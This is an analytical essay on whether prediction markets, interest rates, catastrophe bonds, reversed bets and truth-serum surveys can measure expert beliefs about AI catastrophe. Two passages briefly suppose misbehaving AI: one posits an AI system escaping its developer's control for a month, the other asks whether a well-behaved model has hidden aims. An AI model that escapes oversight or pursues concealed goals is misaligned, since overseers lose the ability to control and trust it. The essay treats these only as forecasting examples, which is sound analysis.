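Professional traders have followed amateurs onto Kalshi. Chernikova (2026) reported their growth for Fortune in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*. UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, a summary of her article, reports a rise from $622.7 million in April to $26.3 billion in October. Eric Zitzewitz, one of the two economists who answered Manski, told Fortune that some of these institutions are market makers. Others offer prices on parlays, which pay only if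 several predictions all come true, or profit from amateurs' mistakes, such as overrating long shots. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, points out that Kalshi's customers also trade against the company's own trading arm.

Parlays and sports contracts made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the thirty days to 20 November 2026, and financial and economic contracts made up less than 1%. Professionals have little reason to trade on an AI safety question that draws few amateurs. Traders may also stay away if they suspect that the person on the other side of the trade works at the company the question is about.

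Hedgers, who trade for insurance, also take the other side. UA.News mentions a fund that used a contract on California's carbon permit auction and a recycling company that protected itself against changes in cardboard prices. Such trades are still a small share of institutional business on Kalshi. Companies could in principle hedge against AI regulation or job losses from AI, but *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* finds too little demand so far to get markets going on AI's labour effects.

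### What a subsidy costs

If a question attracts neither amateurs nor hedgers, a sponsor can fund Hanson's automated market maker to take the other side of trades. The table shows how different values of b, which sets how far each trade moves the price, would affect a market on an AI accident that opens at 10%.

| b | Price after someone buys $10 of yes contracts | Expected profit from correctly raising the price to 20% | Sponsor's largest possible loss |
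|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.9% | $0.44 | $23 |
| 100 | 18.6% | $4.44 | $230 |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | $44 | $2,303 |
| 10,000 | 10.1% | $444 | $23,026 |

When b is 10, anyone with a hunch can spend $10 to raise the market's probability of an accident from 10% to 67%. An expert whose estimate rises from 10% to 20% after an hour's reading can expect to earn only 44 cents by correcting the market. If her time is worth $100 an hour, b must be about 2,250 to cover the reading, and the sponsor can then lose up to about $5,200. The sponsor's average loss is much smaller, about $730, if 10% was the right opening price and traders eventually learn the answer. In practice b would need to be larger, because the expert cannot know beforehand that the reading will change her mind so much.

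Exchanges with order books need a different kind of subsidy. A sponsor can post offers to buy and sell, but risks ending up with contracts that lose their value. The sponsor can instead pay other people to post the offers. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes a programme that pays traders for standing offers close to the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices.

Such payments attract trading whether or not the question is useful. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Polymarket user accidentally put $70,000 of rewards behind a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, and trading volume surged.

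### The cost of waiting for an answer

Kalshi makes traders deposit the full amount they could lose. If that deposit earns nothing for ten years, the trader gives up the interest she could have earned elsewhere. Suppose that an AI accident has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and that a trader knows this, cares only about her average winnings, and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar saved at that rate grows to $1.48 over ten years. A yes contract pays 10 cents on average, so she will buy only below 10/1.48, or about 6.8 cents.

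To sell the contract at π, she must stake 1 − π, and she collects $1 with 90% probability. That payoff is worth 90/1.48, or 60.8 cents, so she will sell only above 39.2 cents. If every trader reasons this way, any price between about 7 and 39 cents can persist, even though they all know the right answer is 10%. The band extends much further above 10 cents than below it because selling a contract on an unlikely event ties up far more money than buying one. The price in a long-dated market on a rare disaster can therefore stay much too high more easily than much too low.

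| Time until the contract pays | Annual interest on stakes | She buys below | She sells above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 9.6 cents | 13.5 cents |
| 5 years | None | 8.2 cents | 26.0 cents |
| 10 years | None | 6.8 cents | 39.2 cents |
| 10 years | 3.5% | 9.3 cents | 15.9 cents |
| 10 years | 4% | 10.0 cents | 10.0 cents |

The last two rows show that an exchange can remove most of the problem by paying interest. They assume that the price stays where she traded and that she reinvests the interest at the same rate. In November 2026, Kalshi paid 3.50% a year on both cash and open positions, which would narrow the ten-year band from 32 cents to under 7. Only users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 qualify. A trader also cannot count on this rate for ten years, because Kalshi can change it at any time. The rate began at 4.05%, according to the company's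 announcement, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*.

Polymarket paid 4.00%, but only on selected contracts. In March 2026 its list had thirteen entries, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. Traders in its AI contracts therefore received no payment to offset the cost of tying up their money.

A larger subsidy does not narrow the band, because a larger b multiplies the trader's expected profit and the money she ties up by the same factor. Interest does not help people who buy contracts on human extinction, since they will never collect. A trader who expects the price to move soon can shorten her wait by selling before the contract resolves, but she is then betting on when other people will change their minds as well as on the event.

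### How much people trade on AI questions

Contracts about AI companies attract far more money than contracts about AI safety. By 28 October 2026, Polymarket traders had exchanged $6 million on when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would first sell shares to the public, and about $3 million on its closing market value. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* puts the total for all such contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi in the tens of millions.

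Polymarket also has a contract on whether the United States will enact an AI safety bill before 2027. By June 2026, 597 people had traded a total of $96,465 on it, or about $160 each, according to Struct's trading data page *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. The total is about a sixtieth of the volume on the timing of Anthropic's share sale, though the two figures date from more than four months apart.

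Very little money can move the price of such a thinly traded contract a long way. Orrery's *The market moved*, from a tracker of Polymarket prices, showed the same contract falling seven points in a day, to 23%, and listed a volume of $151.51. The contract's total volume was far higher, so the $151.51 presumably covers only recent trading. If so, about $150 of trading accompanied a shift that a newspaper might have reported as a change in the law's prospects.

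The forecasting site Metaculus has no trading, but 820 people had answered its similar question by July, more than had bet on Polymarket's a month earlier. The probability on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was 21%, although that question also counts executive orders.

Volume is a poor measure of liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price. If two people pass the same hundred contracts back and forth a hundred times, they create $10,000 of volume, counted at $1 a contract, with only $100 at stake. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay on AI forecasting, cites $5 million of volume on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election and almost $500,000 of open interest (contracts that traders still hold).

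Cheap contracts inflate volume further. On one Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi recorded $3.01 billion of volume. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* that long-shot parlays made up 38% of it, or about $1.1 billion, but involved only $4.1 million of stakes. These figures make sense if Kalshi counted each contract at its potential $1 payout, even though bettors had paid less than half a cent for it.

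The gap between buying and selling prices is a better indicator of liquidity. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,365 of volume in early November 2026. For a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion, a yes contract cost 68.3 cents and a no contract 37.3 cents. Since the pair pays $1, buying no at 37.3 cents amounts to selling yes at 62.7 cents. A trader whose estimate was between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade.

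For a valuation below $1.25 trillion, the same calculation gives 0.6 and 2.4 cents. If a market on a rare AI disaster had the same gap, a government could not use it to tell whether the risk was closer to 1 in 170 or 1 in 40. High volume shows that people noticed the question and had chances to correct the price, but not how much money would move the price today.

### Proposals to seed markets on AI

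*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropists pay to start markets on AI's economic effects. The contracts would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and AI systems' benchmark scores. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly figures for about 830 American occupations could settle the labour contracts. These contracts would not isolate AI's effect, but a student choosing a career mainly wants to know whether the jobs will exist.

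The essay also sets out what makes a contract workable. Anyone must be able to check the outcome, which rules out "AI caused sales to double" because nobody can observe the cause. The figure being traded on must be one that its publisher will keep measuring the same way, and it must be too large for a trader to manipulate. People must also care enough to trade, and existing contracts on unemployment have failed for lack of interest. The essay leaves open how much sponsorship would be enough.

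In the comments on the essay, one reader warned that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce heavy trading and a confident price without adding any information. A Metaculus employee disputed the essay's claim that contests there offer little reward, pointing to a tournament on labour automation with $35,000 in prizes and a team of paid forecasters.

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* considers a larger plan of 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity. Its author would link such forecasts to action, for example by releasing emergency funds when the probability of a hugely damaging AI cyberattack reached a set level.

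Polymarket uses an order book, but Hanson's rule can still show roughly what a $1 million subsidy would achieve. If $1 million were the sponsor's maximum loss on a yes-or-no market opened at 50%, the rule's liquidity parameter, b, would be about 1.44 million. A trader who correctly raised the price from 10% to 11% would stake about $16,000 and expect a profit of about $780. The same $16,000 would earn about $645 in one year at 4% interest, or $1,300 in two. Even with this subsidy, unless the market paid interest on stakes, the trade would earn more than the 4% only if the question settled within little more than a year. The author thinks the plan would be worthwhile if funding were abundant, but that smaller grants to chosen forecasting organisations would be a more efficient use of $100 million.

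### Whether the questions are worth asking

More money would not help if the markets covered the wrong questions. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, complained that almost every AI question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, was about when AI would reach some level of capability. He was researching how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and he rarely needed that answer to plan his day. He wanted to know which recent papers would look correct and valuable in two years, or whether a mathematical theory he might study would ever apply to real systems.

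A Manifold employee replied that markets on capabilities could make it common knowledge that AI was advancing rapidly. Wentworth answered that most people neither trust nor follow prediction markets, and that extra markets on timing added little for those who do. He suggested that a new researcher write down questions such as "how important will I think this approach is in three years?", promise to answer them later, and open a market on each. One reader drew up a list of research programmes and did so.

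Another commenter wanted highly liquid real-money markets on alignment research, and a third replied that American law forbade nearly all of them. The law has since become less of an obstacle, as Kalshi's growth shows, but trading volume on AI safety questions is low, so legal permission alone does not seem to bring traders. Questions about the merits of a research programme would interest even fewer people than questions about a bill in Congress.

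Small groups may be enough for such questions. *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets on 44 published psychology studies that other teams were repeating. Each contract paid if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. There were two rounds with about 45 active traders in each, and every participant received $100 to trade with. An automated market maker using Hanson's rule took the other side of each trade, so participants could trade on what they knew without needing an amateur to bet against.

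Of the 41 repeats that finished in time, 16 succeeded. The final price was on the correct side of 50% for 29 of the 41, or 71%, while the traders' average answers in a survey beforehand were correct for 58%. Predicting failure every time would have been correct for 61%, though nobody knew that in advance. The prices were also too optimistic, averaging 55% when 39% of the studies held up. The market was better at sorting strong studies from weak ones than at giving calibrated probabilities. The result is still encouraging for Wentworth's proposal, because fewer than a hundred researchers with about $9,000 between them produced useful information about which papers to trust. But their questions had clear tests and were answered fairly soon, which may not be true of a market on whether a theory of AI alignment will prove valuable.

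Play money avoids the legal problem and much of the cost. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a play-money exchange with a real-money one on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) also found little difference on sport, but the real-money exchange was more accurate on other events. Questions about AI research are more like those other events, since few people follow them for fun.

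## Can a bet reveal beliefs about a catastrophe that nobody survives?

A large enough subsidy can attract traders to almost any question, but it cannot make their bets reveal what they believe about an event that would leave nobody to spend the winnings. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humans are extinct by the end of 2040. A trader who buys yes and is right will be dead. If yes costs 10 cents, no costs 90 cents and returns $1 to every buyer who lives to 2041. Ignoring interest, traders will buy no until yes costs nothing, whether they think the probability of extinction is 1% or 60%.

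Even after allowing for interest, the contract's price does not reveal beliefs about extinction. A "no" contract and a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date are useful in the same worlds, so they should cost the same, which leaves "yes" worth nothing. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) gives the general rule that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect in worlds where money still has value. However, someone who fears extinction may prefer spending her money today to buying either asset, so her fear can raise the return she demands for waiting even though it cannot affect the odds on the contract.

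### Disasters that leave survivors

After a disaster that kills many people but not everyone, a winning contract may still be worth little. The exchange may have disappeared, the currency may have collapsed, or no court may be able to enforce the debt. Let v be the value of a winning yes contract after the disaster, compared with a dollar in an undisturbed world. It combines the chance that the exchange pays, what the money will buy and how badly the survivor needs it. To a trader who believes the probability is p, a yes contract is worth pv and a no contract 1 − p, so the price π satisfies

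π/(1 − π) = v × p/(1 − p).

| Value of a payout after the disaster (v) | Price when everyone believes 10% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0 | 0% |

The top row shows the hedging effect for people who expect to lose half their wealth. If they also think the exchange has only a one-in-four chance of paying, v falls from 2 to 0.5 and the price falls below their belief. A price of 5.3% therefore implies a belief of 10% if v is 0.5, but 2.7% if v is 2. An exchange has no record of AI disasters from which to estimate v.

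### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays first, while the pessimist can still enjoy the money, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) describes the best-known bet of this kind, between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, and the debt passes to the two men's heirs.

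Suppose that Caplan and Yudkowsky, if sure to be alive in 2030, would each value $129 of spending then the same as $100 of spending in 2017. This implies a real (after-inflation) interest rate of 2% a year over thirteen years. If the probability of doom is p, Caplan's expected repayment is $200(1 − p), which exceeds $129 only if p is below about 35%. Yudkowsky gains if p is higher, so the bet suits both of them if Caplan puts p below that figure and Yudkowsky puts it above.

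But the calculation assumes that Caplan would otherwise have spent the $100. If he would have saved it at 2%, he would have $129 in the worlds where people survive and nothing useful in the others. The bet gives him $200 in the same surviving worlds, so he should prefer it however likely he thinks doom is. Caplan described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. Yudkowsky would have done better with a bank loan at any lower rate, however sure he was of doom. His acceptance may show pessimism, or only that he had no cheaper loan. It may show neither, because Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky wanted the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets.

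*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a repeat of the bet with Greg Colbourn, another pessimist about AI. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Because he would repay double in less than four years, the threshold at a 2% real interest rate rises to about 46%. Colbourn had already accepted a similar bet for €10,000, which the optimist paid to a group that campaigns to pause AI development. According to Caplan, nobody else had tried to make the 2017 bet with him.

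Default risk helps explain why such bets are few and small. If there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky will not repay even though the world survives, Caplan's threshold falls from 35% to 19%. If that chance is 36%, Caplan loses on average even when doom is impossible. A sincere pessimist is a poor credit risk because he has good reason to spend the money. Collateral would protect the lender, but a pessimist who must lock up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend than before. A house works better as collateral because he can keep living in it.

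Reversed bets are also a poor way to measure small probabilities. A lender who wants a 2% real return and believes that doom has a 5% chance over thirteen years should ask for about 2.4% a year. A 5% chance of default would add the same 0.4 percentage points, so an observer could not tell from the interest rate which of the two the lender feared.

Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they would do if they took their view seriously. The lack of borrowing is weak evidence about what most of them believe, because someone who puts extinction at 10% still expects a 90% chance of having to face the debt, and someone who puts it at 60% may prefer to spend money on preventing it.

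### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Governments borrow from millions of people, often with little risk of default, so the rates on their bonds might reveal fears that private bets cannot. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be very rich. Borrowers must then offer more to attract savings. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule,

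r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set σ to 1 and ρ to 1%. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

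The size of the effect depends on how likely investors think extinction is. The table shows the real yield on a thirty-year bond that would otherwise pay 2%, assuming every investor holds the same belief and nothing else changes.

| Believed chance of extinction within thirty years | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% |
| 1% | 2.03% |
| 10% | 2.36% |
| 50% | 4.38% |
| 90% | 10.14% |

A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would be an emergency for any government, yet it would add less than 0.4 of a percentage point to the thirty-year real interest rate. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Beckworth, 2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the American thirty-year real rate at 2.75%. If the rate without any fear of extinction were 2%, a rate of 2.75% would imply a 20% chance of extinction, and if it were 2.5%, the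 implied chance would be 7%. Nobody knows that underlying rate to within half a point. Halperin noted that 2.75% was the highest level in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought monetary policy had probably caused the rise since the pandemic, and that borrowing to build data centres was probably raising rates as well. He claims only that rates are evidence against extreme scenarios in the near future, and says that even 5% growth would be hard to detect.

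There is reasonably good evidence that ordinary growth raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher yields preceded faster growth. They then used professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries and again found that rates rose with expected growth. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily, and none of these countries has grown at close to 30% a year. The argument that expecting extinction also raises rates relies on theory and on studies of how mortality affects saving.

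Chow and colleagues also describe two cases in which fast growth would leave rates unchanged. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they are. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Extinction risk would still raise rates in both of Chow and colleagues' cases, but a disaster that people survive in poverty can lower them, because safe savings would be most valuable afterwards.

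Even a sharp rise in rates would not reveal which outcome investors expected. In an earlier version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi showed that "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (the end of scarcity) have the same effect on asset prices, because an extra dollar is worthless in both.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested how bonds respond to AI news, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and remained lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases made explosive growth or extinction seem closer. The fall was largest around the 17 releases that came when Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI forward. For those releases, the result stayed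 statistically significant in three of the four main versions of the test after Andrews and Farboodi corrected for testing many bonds at once.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points, or expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or some of each. That would be an odd effect of faster AI progress, and they consider other explanations. For example, AI might enrich people who save most of what they gain, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They find little support for the second explanation, since the cost of insuring against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

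Economic models can produce higher or lower interest rates, depending on who gains from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Competition for that share raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a later paper by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen if the people who buy safe bonds do not share in the gains from AI.

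Low rates may also mean that few investors hold strong views about AI, or that those who do have too little money to move the market. Investors who expect explosive growth can bet on rising rates and profit when the growth arrives. Those who expect extinction profit only if other investors come to share their fear early enough for them to spend the winnings. They therefore have much less incentive to correct a mistaken price than investors who expect growth.

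Capital spending is an alternative indicator of expected growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026) point out in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Such spending suggests confidence in AI's earnings, but firms equally confident in those earnings could still disagree completely about extinction.

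### Betting on nearer warning signs

Traders can bet normally on an event that would come before a catastrophe and leave them able to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager on whether American output per person, after inflation, will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. At these odds, the believers in fast growth gain on average if its probability is above 20%. If the boom made everyone 15% richer, each dollar would be worth less to them, but money would still be useful enough that the threshold would rise only to about 22% under logarithmic utility.

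In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes another bet of this kind, with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for good or ill, by the end of 2044. Caplan himself judges whether this has plausibly happened, so the outcome also depends on his honesty.

People can agree on the probability of a warning sign but disagree about how likely catastrophe is if it occurs. Suppose a market gives a 20% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control for a month before 2030. Fatima believes the probability of extinction is 30% if this happens and 1% if it doesn't. George believes the probabilities are 2% and 0.5%. Both accept the market's 20%, but Fatima's overall probability of extinction is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or 6.8%, and George's is 0.8%. These differ by a factor of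 more than eight. A market on extinction after an escape cannot settle the disagreement, because its payout would be as worthless as that of a direct bet on extinction.

The link can also change once people see the sign, since an escape might frighten governments into strict controls and leave the world safer than if nothing had happened. A catastrophe might also arrive without the expected warning. A sign can become useless once everyone expects it. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 was consistently above 95% by the autumn of 2023, so later good news could hardly raise it. Warning-sign markets are most useful when the sign would prompt a decision, such as withdrawing a model. For the risk of catastrophe itself, an organiser could instead pay forecasters to predict one another's answers.

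### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors. The investors put money into a protected account and receive a safe return plus an extra payment, called the spread. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which helps cover the losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, whose author runs an AI-risk start-up, proposes similar bonds for AI, with terms that reward developers for higher safety standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists catastrophe bonds among the possible ways to cover failures of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Its other suggestions include an insurance pool owned by the developers and government backstops. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure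 developers and set their fees by surveying experts.

The spread on such a bond reflects both the probability of disaster and the compensation investors demand for bearing risk. Suppose a one-year bond pays 10% when safe bonds pay 4%, and investors lose everything if an AI accident causes $10 billion of damage. Investors who care only about average returns would accept the bond if they thought the probability of such an accident was at most 5.5%. If investors instead demand 4 of the 6 extra percentage points as compensation for risk, the same bond implies a probability of only 1.9%. That compensation may be larger for AI than for hurricanes, because an AI disaster could also reduce the value of the technology shares that many investors own.

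Analysts can use past storms to estimate the expected loss from hurricanes separately, then treat the rest of the spread as payment for risk. A second article in AI Frontiers calls the lack of historical data the core challenge in insuring AI. Investors would have to rely on experts' models, so the price could count the same few experts' opinions several times instead of providing an independent check on them.

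Investors in an AI catastrophe bond would not demand a higher spread to cover the risk of extinction, because if everyone died they would be no worse off than people who had bought safe government bonds. Extinction risk cancels out of the comparison between the two bonds under Andrews and Farboodi's rule, just as it cancels out of the price of an ordinary contract.

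## How can experts be rewarded for honesty when the answer cannot be checked?

Markets and bonds pay out on events, so they cannot reward honesty about things that nobody will observe, such as whether a well-behaved AI model has hidden aims. Peer prediction schemes instead pay respondents based on how their answers compare with one another's. This can work because experts who study the same AI model see evidence with a common cause, so one expert's honest answer helps predict what the others will answer.

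### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme rewards two respondents when their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 schemes, traces it to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish built in 2004. Two players saw the same picture and scored points if they typed the same label, which gave researchers a cheap way to label pictures. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

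Suppose a ministry asks two hundred researchers whether the probability that a new AI model has hidden aims is high (above 10%) or low. It pays each researcher $10 if their answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Helen believes the risk is high but expects only 34% of the others to say so. She therefore expects to earn $3.40 on average by answering honestly and $6.60 by answering "low". Everyone else who expects to be in the minority has the same reason to hide their view, so the ministry will see more consensus than exists. It will also lose the honest answers of researchers who have noticed something most of their colleagues have missed.

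### Scoring a report as a prediction

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed rewarding honesty by converting each report into a prediction of what another respondent will report, then applying a proper scoring rule to that prediction.

Suppose that 10% of AI models have a certain flaw, and that two auditors run independent tests, each of which is right 80% of the time. An auditor whose test finds the flaw should still think there is only a 31% chance that the model has it, because false alarms outnumber real flaws. She should expect a 38% chance that the other auditor will report a flaw, or 22% if her own test finds nothing. Since both chances are below 50%, paying her for agreement would lead her to report "no flaw" whatever her test showed.

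Under the 2005 scheme, the organiser scores an auditor who reports a flaw as if she had predicted 38%, and one who reports no flaw as if she had predicted 22%. The table shows her average pay if the other auditor is honest and she receives $100 × (1 − Brier loss).

| Her test result | Average pay for reporting a flaw | Average pay for reporting no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | $76.3 | $73.5 |
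| Nothing found | $80.2 | $83.1 |

Honesty pays best in both rows, so it is an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one. If both auditors always report "no flaw", each earns $95.3 every time, compared with an average of $81.3 when both are honest. Neither gains by changing her report alone, since reporting a flaw would cut her pay to $85.2. In this uninformative equilibrium, everyone gives the same answer whatever they know, so the auditors don't need to run their tests.

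In a 2014 experiment by Gao and co-authors, which Lehmann describes, online workers played a very simple version of the game many times. Each received one of two signals and sent one of two reports, and the instructions showed the payment for every combination of reports. The workers soon reached an equilibrium in which they coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while a comparison group that received a fixed fee reported more truthfully.

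Lehmann points out that the repeated rounds made coordination easy to learn. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured the fixed fee. Experts who answer a survey once, without seeing each other's answers, would find it harder to coordinate. But the 2005 scheme would still be hard to use for AI safety, because the organiser must know how common the flaw is and how reliable the tests are, and nobody has these figures for hidden aims.

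### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a scheme in 2004 that gets the missing information from the respondents themselves. His Bayesian truth serum (BTS) asks everyone two questions:

1. Which of these answers do you choose?
2. What percentage of respondents will choose each answer?

The formula, which Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, sets out in full, has two parts. A respondent's information score depends on the answer she chose:

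information score = ln(actual share choosing that answer / predicted share).

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions. The score is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted, and negative if it is less common. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, call answers with positive scores "surprisingly common".

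Her prediction score depends on her answer to the second question. If x_k is the actual share choosing answer k and y_k is the share she predicted,

prediction score = Σ x_k ln(y_k / x_k).

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. It is a form of the logarithmic score, so an expert maximizes its expected value by predicting honestly. Her total score is the sum of the two parts.

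Suppose that 30% of the two hundred researchers answer "high risk", and that all of them had predicted 20%.

| Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Low risk | ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.16 |

A researcher who had predicted 30% would have lost nothing on her prediction, and one who had predicted 10% would have lost 0.15. The totals always average zero across respondents, so the scheme moves money from some respondents to others. An organiser who wants nobody to end up paying has to add a fixed fee for each respondent.

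### Why an honest answer should be surprisingly common

Helen does not know which answer will be surprisingly common, so she needs a reason to expect it will be the one she believes.

Suppose the researchers all start from the same beliefs. The evidence about the model is either worrying, in which case 40% of them will conclude that the risk is high, or reassuring, in which case 10% will. Before anyone looks, both cases are equally likely. Helen studies the model and concludes that the risk is high. Her conclusion makes worrying evidence more likely, so she raises its probability from 50% to 80% and expects 34% of researchers to agree with her. Ivan concludes that the risk is low, so he lowers the probability of worrying evidence to 40% and expects 22% to answer "high".

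Helen expects 34% of respondents to answer "high". She knows that people like Ivan will predict only 22%, so the average prediction must fall between the two. She therefore expects "high" to be surprisingly common, even though she expects to be in the minority. Ivan expects 78% to answer "low" but knows that people like Helen will predict only 66%, so he expects "low" to be surprisingly common. The table is for a large group in which everyone else answers honestly.

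| Respondent | Expected information score for "high" | Expected information score for "low" | Answer favoured by payment for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen, who believes "high" | 0.17 | −0.12 | Low |
| Ivan, who believes "low" | −0.33 | 0.02 | Low |

Both experts do best by being honest if everyone else is honest. Prelec proves that this holds for any common prior under which different opinions lead to different predictions.

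The argument requires people to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and there is good evidence that they do. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Students who were willing expected more of the others to be willing than students who were unwilling did. Psychologists called this a false consensus effect and treated it as a bias. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, because a person's own opinion is a sample of one.

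When everyone is honest, the total score also ranks respondents by the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinions. Helen gave an 80% probability to the evidence being worrying, and Ivan gave it 40%. If the evidence is worrying, her total exceeds his by ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. If it is reassuring, his exceeds hers by ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. In effect, Prelec's formula applies a logarithmic score to a question that no outcome will ever settle, but the question is how researchers' opinions are distributed, not whether the model has hidden aims.

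### Do AI experts fit the assumptions?

If experts share a common prior, those who give the same answer should also make the same prediction. The survey collects both, so an organiser can check this. Lehmann found no study that reported this check, and notes that in other forecasting data people often started from very different beliefs.

AI researchers may disagree because of a general outlook they have held for years rather than because of what they have seen in a particular model. Suppose Helen's answer reflects such an outlook, and everyone knows that 20% of researchers share it. She then learns nothing new about her colleagues from her own opinion. She predicts 20%, as everyone else does, and expects no reward whichever answer she gives, so the scheme gives her no incentive either to be honest or to lie.

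Experts who disagree about how common a view is can expect to score higher by lying. Julia also believes that the risk is high. After years of arguing with colleagues, she thinks that only 10% of them agree with her and that alarming news stories have led the others to predict 20%. She expects an honest answer to score ln(0.10/0.20), or −0.69, and "low" to score ln(0.90/0.80), or 0.12. BTS gives minorities a reason to be honest only when they expect their view to be more common than others predict. Pessimists who feel outnumbered and misunderstood may well expect it to be less common.

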